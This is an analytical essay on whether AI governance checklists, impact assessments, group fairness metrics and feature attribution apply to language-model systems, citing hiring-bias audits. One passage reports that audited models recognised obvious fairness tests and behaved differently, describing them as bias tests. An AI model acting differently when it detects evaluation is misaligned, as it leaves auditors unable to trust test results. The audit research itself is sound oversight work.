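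Waiting can also prevent bad rules. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which governments may expose people to harm by acting too slowly or regulate badly by acting without enough technical understanding. For example, a test for AI agents designed in 2023 would have been mostly guesswork.

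How far this justifies the lag depends on which systems public bodies run, and the evidence on that is incomplete. DWP, for example, does not disclose how often it uses its model. American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but counting entries gives a drafting assistant the same weight as a system that affects thousands of benefit claims. To judge priorities, a regulator would need to know how many people each system affects and what happens to them when it is wrong.

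Regulators also can't reliably infer the type of technology from the type of decision. A company can now sort CVs with a language model, and one participant in Singapore's pilot used generative AI to screen job candidates. A regulator that concentrates on recruitment because it is high-risk will therefore need tests for both generative AI and conventional systems.

The case for starting with predictive models was strong in 2022 but has weakened since. The British government now uses a language model to answer citizens' questions, and Singapore's government is testing agents. The case also does little to justify the EU's delay, because the European standard on bias, which recruiters and lenders could use for their predictive models, is still a draft.

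## Do documentation and process checks carry over?

Most process checks carry over to language-model applications because they concern the organisation, which changes less than its technology. But they are weak evidence of how a system behaves, and some require information that only the model's developer has.

### AI Verify's labels

When Singapore updated AI Verify's checklist in May 2025, it labelled every item "traditional AI", "generative AI" or both. The AI Verify Foundation's document has 112 items under 11 principles. The last column of the table gives the number of items in the interactive checklist on the foundation's website.

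| Principle | Traditional only | Generative only | Both | Online checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Explainability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | 0 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Fairness | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Data governance | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 0 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
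| Human agency and oversight | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** | **94** | **106** |

The online checklist seems to contain only the items for generative AI, so its item count for each principle should equal "generative only" plus "both". The counts match for seven principles and differ by two to four items for the others, so a company that reports its results should name the version it used.

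Five of the 112 items are technical tests and the other 107 are process checks. Of the 99 process checks for traditional AI, 93 also apply to generative AI. Of the three technical tests for traditional AI, only the robustness test does, and it is really two tests under one number. Testers use the original toolkit's test for predictive models, but for generative models they rewrite benchmark prompts with typos or synonyms. The other two tests, for feature contributions and group fairness, which rely on fixed inputs and stored answers, apply only to traditional AI.

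The labels are the judgement of the people who wrote the checklist, and some are debatable. The checklist labels consulting affected communities about what fairness means as a check for traditional AI only, although people can have views on a chatbot's fairness too. NIST (2025) lists the same check as relevant in a mapping of AI Verify to American guidance on generative AI. Companies with generative systems also have to monitor breaches of their fairness metrics, yet the check on choosing those metrics is for traditional AI only.

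### What the checks have in common

The 14 security checks show most clearly why process checks carry over. They cover staff training, access controls, suppliers, incident plans, the disposal of old data and similar matters, and much of the list would also apply to a payroll database. A company can use attendance records to prove that it trained its staff, whether those staff run a credit-scoring model or a chatbot.

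Other checks carry over because their wording is loose. To pass the repeatability check, a company runs the same input several times and confirms that the outputs are "consistent/similar" within limits it sets itself, so a chatbot can pass even if it phrases its answer differently each time.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. Unlike AI Verify, it produces a score. According to Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department calculates the score as follows:

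1. It answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. If it gets at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. It converts the result to a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

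Higher levels bring stricter requirements. From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert has to review the project.

Because the deduction is based on a department's own answers about its safeguards, those answers can exempt it from the peer review that would check them. Suppose a department has a raw score of 48, or 28% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level II and needs a peer review. With 62, its score drops to 40.8, or 24%, which is Level I, and it no longer needs one.

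Departments that don't know an answer have to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it makes the system look safer when the question is about risk. That matters for a department that rents a model and knows little about how it was built.

Many of the questions apply to any technology. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) requires departments to state whether a decision is reversible, how long its effects could last and how people can challenge it. These questions make as much sense for a language model that recommends refusing a benefit as for a predictive model.

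The questions about the algorithm fit less well. One asks whether the model is "discriminative" or "generative" and gives naïve Bayes as an example of the second. Naïve Bayes, a simple method for sorting cases into categories, is generative in an older, statistical sense, but it doesn't write text. Another question asks whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so a department could truthfully answer "yes" even if the stated reason had nothing to do with the decision.

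The label "content generation" is also misleading, because the questionnaire's definition includes sorting and prioritising material. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a department selected this label for an employment insurance project that involved prioritising active claims. The project had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I with no peer review. A reader searching the published assessments for chatbots could easily mistake this project for one.

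Departments also have to rate how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, but no question covers how often this happens.

Many generative systems are outside the questionnaire's scope. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not one that directs the public to government websites. The directive also doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that set the agency up. The OECD reports that the agency has launched a public generative AI chatbot for tax information.

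### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, depends even less on the type of model. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI projects. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists controls such as having an AI policy, giving staff a way to report concerns, documenting data and computing resources, and assessing the system's impact. The foundation matches the controls on policy, roles and resources to the parts of AI Verify on accountability and organisation, which have no technical tests.

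A bank could meet these controls in much the same way for a loan model and a chatbot. The standard therefore carries over with little change, but two banks that comply could still have chatbots with very different error rates. A buyer can treat compliance as evidence that a supplier is well organised, but should ask for test results separately.

### Logging inputs and outputs

One of AI Verify's most useful checks for a language-model application is whether the company logs all inputs and outputs and keeps them long enough for someone to review. If a benefits chatbot tells a claimant only the maximum advance and she complains when she receives less, a reviewer can use the logs to see what the chatbot told her.

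For a predictive model, one row in a table might be enough: the claim data, the score, the model's version and the officer's decision. To investigate the chatbot's answer, the office needs a longer record:

- the claimant's question and her earlier messages
- the office's standing instructions to the model
- the passages that the search retrieved
- the model's version and settings
- the answer, before and after any filtering.

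An investigator might discover from this record that the search found the page on the maximum but missed the page on personal circumstances. The office could then fix the search and look for other conversations with the same fault. If it had logged only the question and the answer, it would know that the answer was incomplete but not why. AI Verify's separate check for generative AI covers part of this. Its examples of evidence include prompt logs and links between answers and specific source passages.

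Logs matter more for a chatbot than for a predictive model, because asking the question again may not reproduce the answer and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. The log could then be the only evidence of what happened. Logs also create a privacy risk, because people give chatbots personal details that no form would have asked for. The office has to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

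The check itself carries over unchanged, although the log has to contain more.

### Recording how a closed model was trained

AI Verify also checks whether the company tracks the code, source data and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for training, such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of examples) behind each version of its model. A bank that trained its own loan model can supply all of this, but a council that rents a closed language model can't, because the developer seldom discloses its training data or settings in such detail.

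AI Verify Foundation nevertheless labels this check as suitable for both types of AI. It gives the same label to four other reproducibility checks about training, including one on keeping versions of the training data. The labels are accurate for a company that develops a generative model, and partly accurate for one that adapts an open-weight model with its own data. But the checks don't work for a deployer of a closed model. The council can answer "not applicable", but a buyer learns nothing about the model from a row of such answers.

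The checklist has two fallbacks for models from outside suppliers. In the first, the company shows that it tried to find out how the supplier built the model, what data the supplier used and when the model performs poorly. An unanswered email could count as evidence. In the second, the company prepares its own test set and uses it to check the supplier's accuracy claims. The second fallback is much more informative because somebody has to run the system.

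The council could also record what it does control, such as its instructions, its source documents and the date of each model change, and rerun its test set after every change. This would replace the original check and serve a similar purpose, connecting a change in behaviour to its cause.

Canada has the same difficulty. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests that departments give reviewers the model's hyperparameters and the origin of its data. It also tells departments to make sure that documents are available from outside developers, but a department has little power to make a large AI company provide them. The questionnaire is more realistic, since departments can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data is biased, as long as they explain why.

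### Do completed assessments predict how a system behaves?

No published study appears to have tested whether systems with better paperwork make fewer errors. A good study would collect completed assessments, test each system independently and compare the results. This would be hard, because the systems perform different tasks and many departments would have to give researchers access.

The nearest study, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), examines the Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. It compares the immigration department's published assessment and its peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but the applicants couldn't tell how the department reached its decisions, so they compared cases with one another to work out the rules. Das and colleagues also found that waiting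 and uncertainty did harm that the assessment did not adequately capture. In the 2025 version of the questionnaire, departments can tick a box for having clear time frames without giving the actual waiting times.

This is good evidence that a completed assessment can leave out things that matter to the people affected. It doesn't show whether the system sorted applications correctly, because applicants on Reddit can't see how the system classified them, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post.

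*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a different criticism, based on a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews. The assessment includes little discussion of why the tool might have bad effects, and too little information about the tool's training and design for outsiders to recommend improvements. One example can't show how common this problem is, but it is likely to be worse for closed models, because their users know less about the design.

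Peer review only partly makes up for these gaps. The Canadian guide tells reviewers to check the department's answers against supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, so a diligent one could still test it, but a review can meet the guide's terms without any testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rubric that rates the quality of the outcomes as well as the maturity of the process, which would at least prevent good paperwork from being accepted in place of good results.

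Defenders of process checks can reply that the purpose of records is to make later investigation possible. AI Verify's checklist gives this as a reason for logging, and the argument is convincing for logs. CAISI could not search transcripts for cheating if nobody had kept them, and without logs the benefits office could not find the other claimants who received the incomplete answer. Canada's questions about audit trails are valuable for the same reason. They cover which version of a system contributed to each decision and when an officer overruled it.

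The argument is weaker for a policy document or a training certificate, which may show who was responsible but not what the system did. Even a complete log helps only if somebody has a reason to open it. People who don't know that an algorithm is scoring them, as in the Dutch welfare system, can't ask for its records. An organisation that relies on logs should therefore read a sample of them regularly, including conversations that nobody has complained about.

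## Do group fairness metrics carry over?

Group fairness metrics carry over unchanged to a language model that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, as long as testers know which group each person belongs to and, for some metrics, the correct decision in each case. If the model writes free text about people, testers first have to turn the text into something they can count. The metrics don't work for a general-purpose chatbot with no fixed task or population.

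### Four metrics and one example

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs, and the model either advances each applicant to an interview or rejects them. Four common metrics, three of which are also used in India's Fairness Score, compare how the model treats two groups, A and B. In the formulas, P(advances | A) is the share of group A that advances, and P(advances | qualified, A) is the share of group A's qualified applicants who advance.

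- Statistical parity difference (ideally 0): P(advances | A) − P(advances | B)
- Disparate impact ratio (ideally 1): P(advances | B) ÷ P(advances | A)
- Equal opportunity: P(advances | qualified, A) = P(advances | qualified, B)
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(advances | unqualified, A) = P(advances | unqualified, B)

The employer tests the model on 200 applicants from each group.

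| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Advanced | 100 | 76 |
| Qualified | 120 | 90 |
| Qualified and advanced | 90 | 66 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 10 | 10 |

The model advances 50% of group A and 38% of group B, which gives a statistical parity difference of 0.12 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.76. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.02 to 0.22, so there is probably a real gap, but it could be small or large.

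Equal opportunity, however, nearly holds. The model advances 75% of the qualified applicants in group A and 73% of those in group B. Equalised odds is also close to holding, because the model advances 12.5% of the unqualified applicants in group A and 9% in group B. Most of the overall gap arises because 60% of group A is qualified, compared with 45% of group B. If the model had advanced qualified and unqualified applicants in group B at the same rates as in group A, about 81 people from group B would have advanced instead of 76.

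The employer can't equalise every rate at once, so it has to decide which kind of equality matters most. To equalise the overall rates, the model would have to advance 100 people from group B, which has only 90 qualified applicants. If it also kept equal opportunity at 75%, it would have to advance about 30% of group B's unqualified applicants, compared with 12.5% of group A's.

It also has to decide who counts as qualified. If the definition requires an unbroken work history, for example, it may exclude many parents, and a model could satisfy equal opportunity while repeating that unfairness. IMDA likewise says in its Starter Kit that a test can compare a model's decisions with the correct answers on file, but that somebody has to judge whether those answers are fair.

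### The four-fifths rule

A ratio of 0.76 breaks the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted in 1978. As the National Law Review explains, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines define selection procedures broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

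Breaking the four-fifths rule is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), a court would also ask which population is the right comparison, whether the gap is statistically significant and whether the employer's practice caused it. The employer could then defend the practice as necessary. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, which Watkins and colleagues consider neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding.

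The rule's main statistical weakness is that it ignores sample size. If the employer had tested only 50 people per group and advanced 25 from one and 19 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.76, but a gap of that size could easily occur by chance. With 20,000 people per group, rates of 50% and 45% would give a ratio of 0.90 and pass, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

Software makers have adapted the rule into a general measure called "disparate impact". The original rule compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, but the usual software formula compares a minority with the majority, so it can miss a disadvantaged majority. The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the example, the model rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B. Dividing the smaller rejection rate by the larger gives 0.81, so the same decisions would appear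 to pass.

Watkins and colleagues also object to using the threshold outside employment, the kind of use the World Privacy Forum looked for in its survey. In lending, for example, regulators may ask whether a less discriminatory model would work equally well.

The rule is losing official support in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office removed references to them from federal hiring regulations on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the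 White House for review.

Employers may still want to calculate the ratio. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) said the change does not mean companies can stop checking for adverse impact. But a toolkit that uses 80% as a pass mark now needs a better reason for that threshold than its place in American guidelines.

### What happens when the output is text

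Suppose the model writes a short summary of each applicant for a recruiter but makes no decision. Group fairness metrics depend on terms that are clear for a decision but not for a summary, and these terms are even less clear for a general chatbot.

| Term in the formulas | Screening decision | Summary of an applicant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advances" | The model says yes | No equivalent, unless the summary contains a recommendation | Differs with every question |
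| "Qualified" | Experts' verdict on the CV | Experts can check the facts, but there is no single correct tone | Differs with every question |
| Group A or B | The applicant's group | The applicant's group | Often unknown, and the answer may concern somebody else |
| Share of the group | Share of applicants | Share of summaries with some countable feature | Depends on which questions the tester chose |

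A summary might call one applicant "a dependable colleague" and another "a decisive leader". Neither phrase is a favourable outcome in itself, since a recruiter may prefer one for a nurse and the other for a manager. A tester could count how often "decisive" appears for men and for women and apply the formula for statistical parity, but equal shares may not be the right goal if the applicants' experience differs.

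Equal opportunity is harder to apply because it compares people who deserve the same outcome, and there is no record of which adjectives each applicant deserves. A general chatbot doesn't even have a group of applicants from which to calculate a rate, since one user wants help with a cover letter and another asks about rent.

### Singapore's parity and perturbation tests

IMDA's solution is to extract a decision from the text. If a hiring application writes a summary, the tester needs a defined way to convert it into "recommended" or "not recommended". The Starter Kit then uses the same ten fairness formulas as AI Verify, although AI Verify's checklist labels group fairness testing as suitable only for traditional AI. Both positions make sense because the formulas work on decisions, whatever kind of model made them.

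The Starter Kit calls this comparison parity testing. The tester:

1. collects realistic cases, with enough people from each group and enough correct acceptances and rejections within each group
2. runs the application several times and fixes any inconsistency before trying to measure bias
3. compares each decision with the correct one and calculates error rates by group
4. chooses the metric that matches the organisation's priorities.

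The last step depends partly on whether a person reviews the recommendations. If a recruiter will check everyone the model advances, IMDA suggests comparing the share of qualified people who advance, which is the equal opportunity metric. The recruiter can catch unqualified applicants but won't see qualified ones the model rejected. If nobody reviews the results, the employer may prefer to compare the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. In the earlier example, that share is 90% for group A and 87% for group B.

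Perturbation testing doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's sex, and checks whether the decision changes. Some details reveal a characteristic indirectly. In Singapore, for instance, having completed National Service suggests that an applicant is a male citizen. IMDA advises testers to change details one at a time and also in combinations, such as gender and caring responsibilities, because a bias may appear only when both are present.

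The simplest measure is the flip rate, the percentage of decisions that change. Testers can also measure how far a score or rank moves. Sometimes the decision stays the same but the explanation becomes stereotyped, for example by calling a woman "naturally suited" to a role. A program can detect a changed decision, but only a person or a model judge is likely to notice a changed explanation.

IMDA used a test of Mind Interview, a Taiwanese product that scores job candidates' interview answers, as a case study. The testing firm Asenion invented candidates of different genders and ethnicities, gave them all the same answers, and compared their scores using the four-fifths rule. The design is good, but the threshold is too lenient for it. Groups of real applicants may have different selection rates for legitimate reasons, because their qualifications differ. When every candidate gives the same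 answers, a fair tool should score every group almost equally, so a ratio of 0.85 would point to bias even though it passes the rule.

The Starter Kit recommends no standard benchmark for biased decisions. Organisations differ in how they define fairness, which characteristics they allow to influence a decision and which outcomes they consider correct. For example, a lender may consider income, but a landlord's chatbot that only books viewings probably shouldn't. IMDA treats stereotypes and hateful language as undesirable content, not as biased decisions.

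### Audits of hiring decisions

Researchers have run perturbation tests on language models at a much larger scale than most companies could. Algorithmic bias is also a legal issue. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes recruitment software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each advertisement was matched with four pairs of made-up applicants. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

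GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment with real employers. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

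Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The results for newer models are strong, but they tested only one older model. It is plausible that developers' training against bias caused the change, but the experiment didn't test this.

The four-fifths rule would probably miss most of these gaps. A gap of 2.12 points breaks it only if fewer than about 11% of White applicants receive a favorable decision from the model. In a well-known field experiment in Boston and Chicago, by contrast, employers called back so few people that a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names. A regulator that looks at only the difference or only the ratio between two groups' rates could misjudge how serious a bias is.

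The flip rate measures how often a model gives the two applicants in a pair different answers, which neither measure captures. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 5.8% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in about 15%. Llama's overall gap was only 3.01 points because most of the changes in one direction cancelled out changes in the other. Some of those flips may have nothing to do with race. To find out, a tester would also need to swap one White name for another and see how often the answer changes.

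Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included this kind of control. They sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, a total of 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to check Lukk's (2026) finding that models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

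They found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Asking the models to submit decisions through a function call, as an agent would, made no clear difference.

The models did respond to the order of the list. The person listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race on the same ranking, although the margin of error is too wide to be sure that order matters more than race. An audit that always listed White applicants first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

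The models also detected obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked all four equally every time. In separate sessions, the models usually described such requests as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applicants with different qualifications, in which each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

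The auditors added artificial disparities to some rankings to check that their method could detect bias. The method recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 places, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.05 or 0.10. For loans and emergency patients, it could have missed a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported. The audit is therefore good evidence against large effects of names in these tasks, but weaker evidence against small ones.

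A useless screening model that advances everyone would pass every name-swap test. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026) therefore tested whether four models responded to qualifications as well as whether they ignored names. They wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications, and asked 15 experts to review the job descriptions and paired CVs. In their tests, the models showed little or no bias based on race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

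The format of the decision mattered more. Numerical scores generally distinguished stronger CVs from weaker ones better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two applicants, the order of the CVs influenced the choice. Evidence on caste is still mixed. Roy and colleagues also cite Zaveri and Shah (2025), who found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

Simple tests may underestimate bias in realistic use. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic context to their prompts and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. An employer should therefore test its own prompt with its own job descriptions instead of relying on a published result for the same model.

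### Different outputs, different verdicts

A product may pass a fairness test on its decisions but fail one on its other outputs. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They then asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale.

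All five models estimated average salaries between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions. The recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. The rationales described women with more words about warmth and fewer about agency, such as initiative or leadership. An auditor who checked only the job lists would have found much less to worry about than one who checked the salaries.

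Part of this difference came from the test materials, which used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The differences in the rationales mostly followed the descriptive words. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the gaps may differ in size in newer systems.

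*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied free text, which is harder to compare than numerical salary estimates. Four fairly small models wrote nearly a million summaries of CVs that carried names from eight race and gender groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job.

Changing the name left the facts in the summaries largely the same, and average sentiment differed by less than 0.01 between groups on a scale from −1 to 1. But in a few cases the wording of the final sentence changed considerably, and this affected the decisions of a second model that used the summaries to assess applicants. The changes did not consistently favour one group, so Nghiem and colleagues call the result "symmetric instability".

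Suppose changing the name on a CV makes the summary worse for ten of 100 men and ten of 100 women. The two groups have the same rate of bad summaries, so the statistical parity difference is zero, yet 20 people have worse summaries because of their names. Group metrics can't detect this, but a perturbation test can if the tester looks at individual pairs as well as the average, and runs each CV more than once under the same name to see how much the text varies by chance. Nghiem and colleagues generated each summary twice to measure this variation.

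### Fairness Cards

Testing open-ended text involves so many choices that two competent auditors can reach different conclusions about the same model. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth argue in *Position* (2026) that this is the main obstacle to making generative models fairer. Developers already have ways to reduce bias, such as changing the training data or adding filters, but nobody can tell which work if every study measures something different.

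They showed the problem using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it for four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted how many outputs contained words linked to stereotypes. An auditor might raise an alarm if the rate exceeded 5% for any group. The table shows the highest rate among the four groups.

| Type of text | Highest rate | Alarm at 5%? |
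|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Yes |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | Yes |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Yes |
| Personnel memo | 4% | No |

An auditor would have approved the model after testing only memos, but flagged it for every group after testing only stories. The rate also varied between 9.4% and 12.5% across runs that used the same prompts but different random seeds.

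The experiment is convincing about the choice of prompts but less so about fairness between groups. A model may use more stereotypes in fiction than in memos, which wouldn't make either audit wrong. The alarm also measures how often stereotypes occur, whereas a group fairness metric measures whether they occur more often for some groups. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined all four types of text, the groups looked nearly identical. The memo result is also close to the limit. With about 200 outputs per group, a measured rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%.

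Their proposed remedy is a Fairness Card, a short document that anyone making a fairness claim would publish alongside it. The card has eight required fields, illustrated here with examples for a product that summarises CVs.

| Field | What the card might say |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Model version, standing instructions and filters |
| Intended use | Summaries for recruiters, with no automatic rejection |
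| Harms in scope | Stereotypes, or weaker praise for the same experience |
| Groups | Sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two |
| Test procedure | Prompts, paraphrases, name swaps, number of runs and treatment of refusals |
| Metrics and decision rules | Scoring method, pass mark and the reason for it |
| Mitigations and trade-offs | Removal of names, and any useful facts lost with them |
| Monitoring | A repeat of the test after each model update |

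The entry on refusals could be particularly useful. Auditors often discard refusals as missing data, but a chatbot that refuses more questions about one religion than another gives some people a worse service. Refusal is also a yes-or-no outcome, so testers can calculate a statistical parity difference for it even when the answers are free text. In the Qwen experiment, the model almost never refused, so counting refusals made no difference.

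Current reports from AI companies are hard to compare on bias. Vladimirova and colleagues note that Mixtral's developers reported results on two bias benchmarks, GPT-5's report mentions one, and DeepSeek's includes little or nothing about bias. A card would at least show a buyer which tests a developer had run and which it had left out.

Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that the card can't stop a company from choosing prompts on which its product does well, and that it doesn't settle which groups or harms should count. They respond to the charge of box-ticking by saying that the card standardises what people disclose, not what fairness means. That is a reasonable answer if outsiders can rerun the test. But they may not be able to rerun it on a closed model that changes without notice, and the card would then describe a test nobody else can check.

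### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) doubt that better evaluation could ever show that a general-purpose model is fair. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, they argue that the established definitions of fairness either make no sense for such a model or could not be met in practice.

Their main argument is that fairness depends on context. A group fairness metric needs a target population, such as the defendants in one court district, and a model that is fair to one population may not be fair to another. A language model serves many populations at once, and its training text isn't a list of people from which anyone could calculate rates. Which characteristics should influence an answer also depends on the task. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's. Removing such information from the model for every task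 would therefore make some answers worse.

Removing this information may not be possible. A bank can delete the "sex" column from a table, but other columns may still give clues. Text is full of such clues, and language models can often guess a writer's age, location or gender from a few posts. Anthis and colleagues add that equal results across groups in a test are seldom enough to establish fairness, because the test may not resemble how people use the model.

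They also point out that fairness does not "compose", meaning that two parts that are each fair alone may be unfair together. For instance, a summariser could describe one group slightly more vaguely without misleading a careful reader. A screening model that penalises vagueness equally for everyone would then reject more people from that group. The employer would find this only by testing the two models together.

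Anthis and colleagues do not prove their case mathematically for language models, and they accept that a new definition of fairness might avoid their objections. Their case is much stronger against a claim that a model such as GPT-5 is fair in general than against a claim about one product, because an employer that screens nurses in one city knows its applicants, its decision and the law it has to follow. Anthis and colleagues themselves support tests for particular contexts.

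Vladimirova and colleagues reply that differences between contexts make disclosure more important, since a buyer needs to know which context a test covered. The two positions are compatible on this point. A developer's fairness score can help an employer choose which models to try, but the employer still has to test the finished product on the people it will affect.

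## Does feature attribution carry over?

Feature attribution has to be redesigned to work on a language-model application. Testers can measure how much each retrieved document contributed to an answer, but scoring every word of a long prompt takes too much computation, and the results are hard to interpret. With agents, attribution doesn't show where a task went wrong. SHAP and LIME, the two best-known methods, can mislead even on predictive models, yet Andrews reports that six of the 18 governance tools in the World Privacy Forum's survey mentioned at least one of them.

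### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the input features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. The share of feature i, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) explain in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is:

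φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket weights that change so that every order in which the features could join counts equally.

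Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and existing debt, to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1. For one applicant, the scores are:

| Features known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding income first raises the score by 0.20, from 0.40 to 0.60. Adding it second raises the score by 0.40, from 0.30 to 0.70, so its average contribution is 0.30. Adding debt lowers the score by 0.10 if it comes first and raises it by 0.10 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. The two attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.40 and 0.70.

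Removing the debt information would lower the score from 0.70 to 0.60, and a lender that approves applicants who score at least 0.65 would then refuse this one. Perhaps debt lowers the score by itself but raises it when income is high, because it then suggests a good repayment record. A chart of these results would have a tall bar for income and no bar for debt, and most readers would conclude that the model doesn't use debt. A single number per feature can't show that one feature's effect depends on another.

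The chart also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt, because the calculation treats omitted debt as unknown rather than zero.

LIME makes altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. With the four rows above as the copies and equal weights, LIME would give income 0.30 and debt 0, the same as SHAP. If each missing feature halved a copy's weight, the results would be 0.33 and 0.03. The debt figure would then be slightly closer to debt's actual effect on this applicant, 0.10, but would still leave out most of it.

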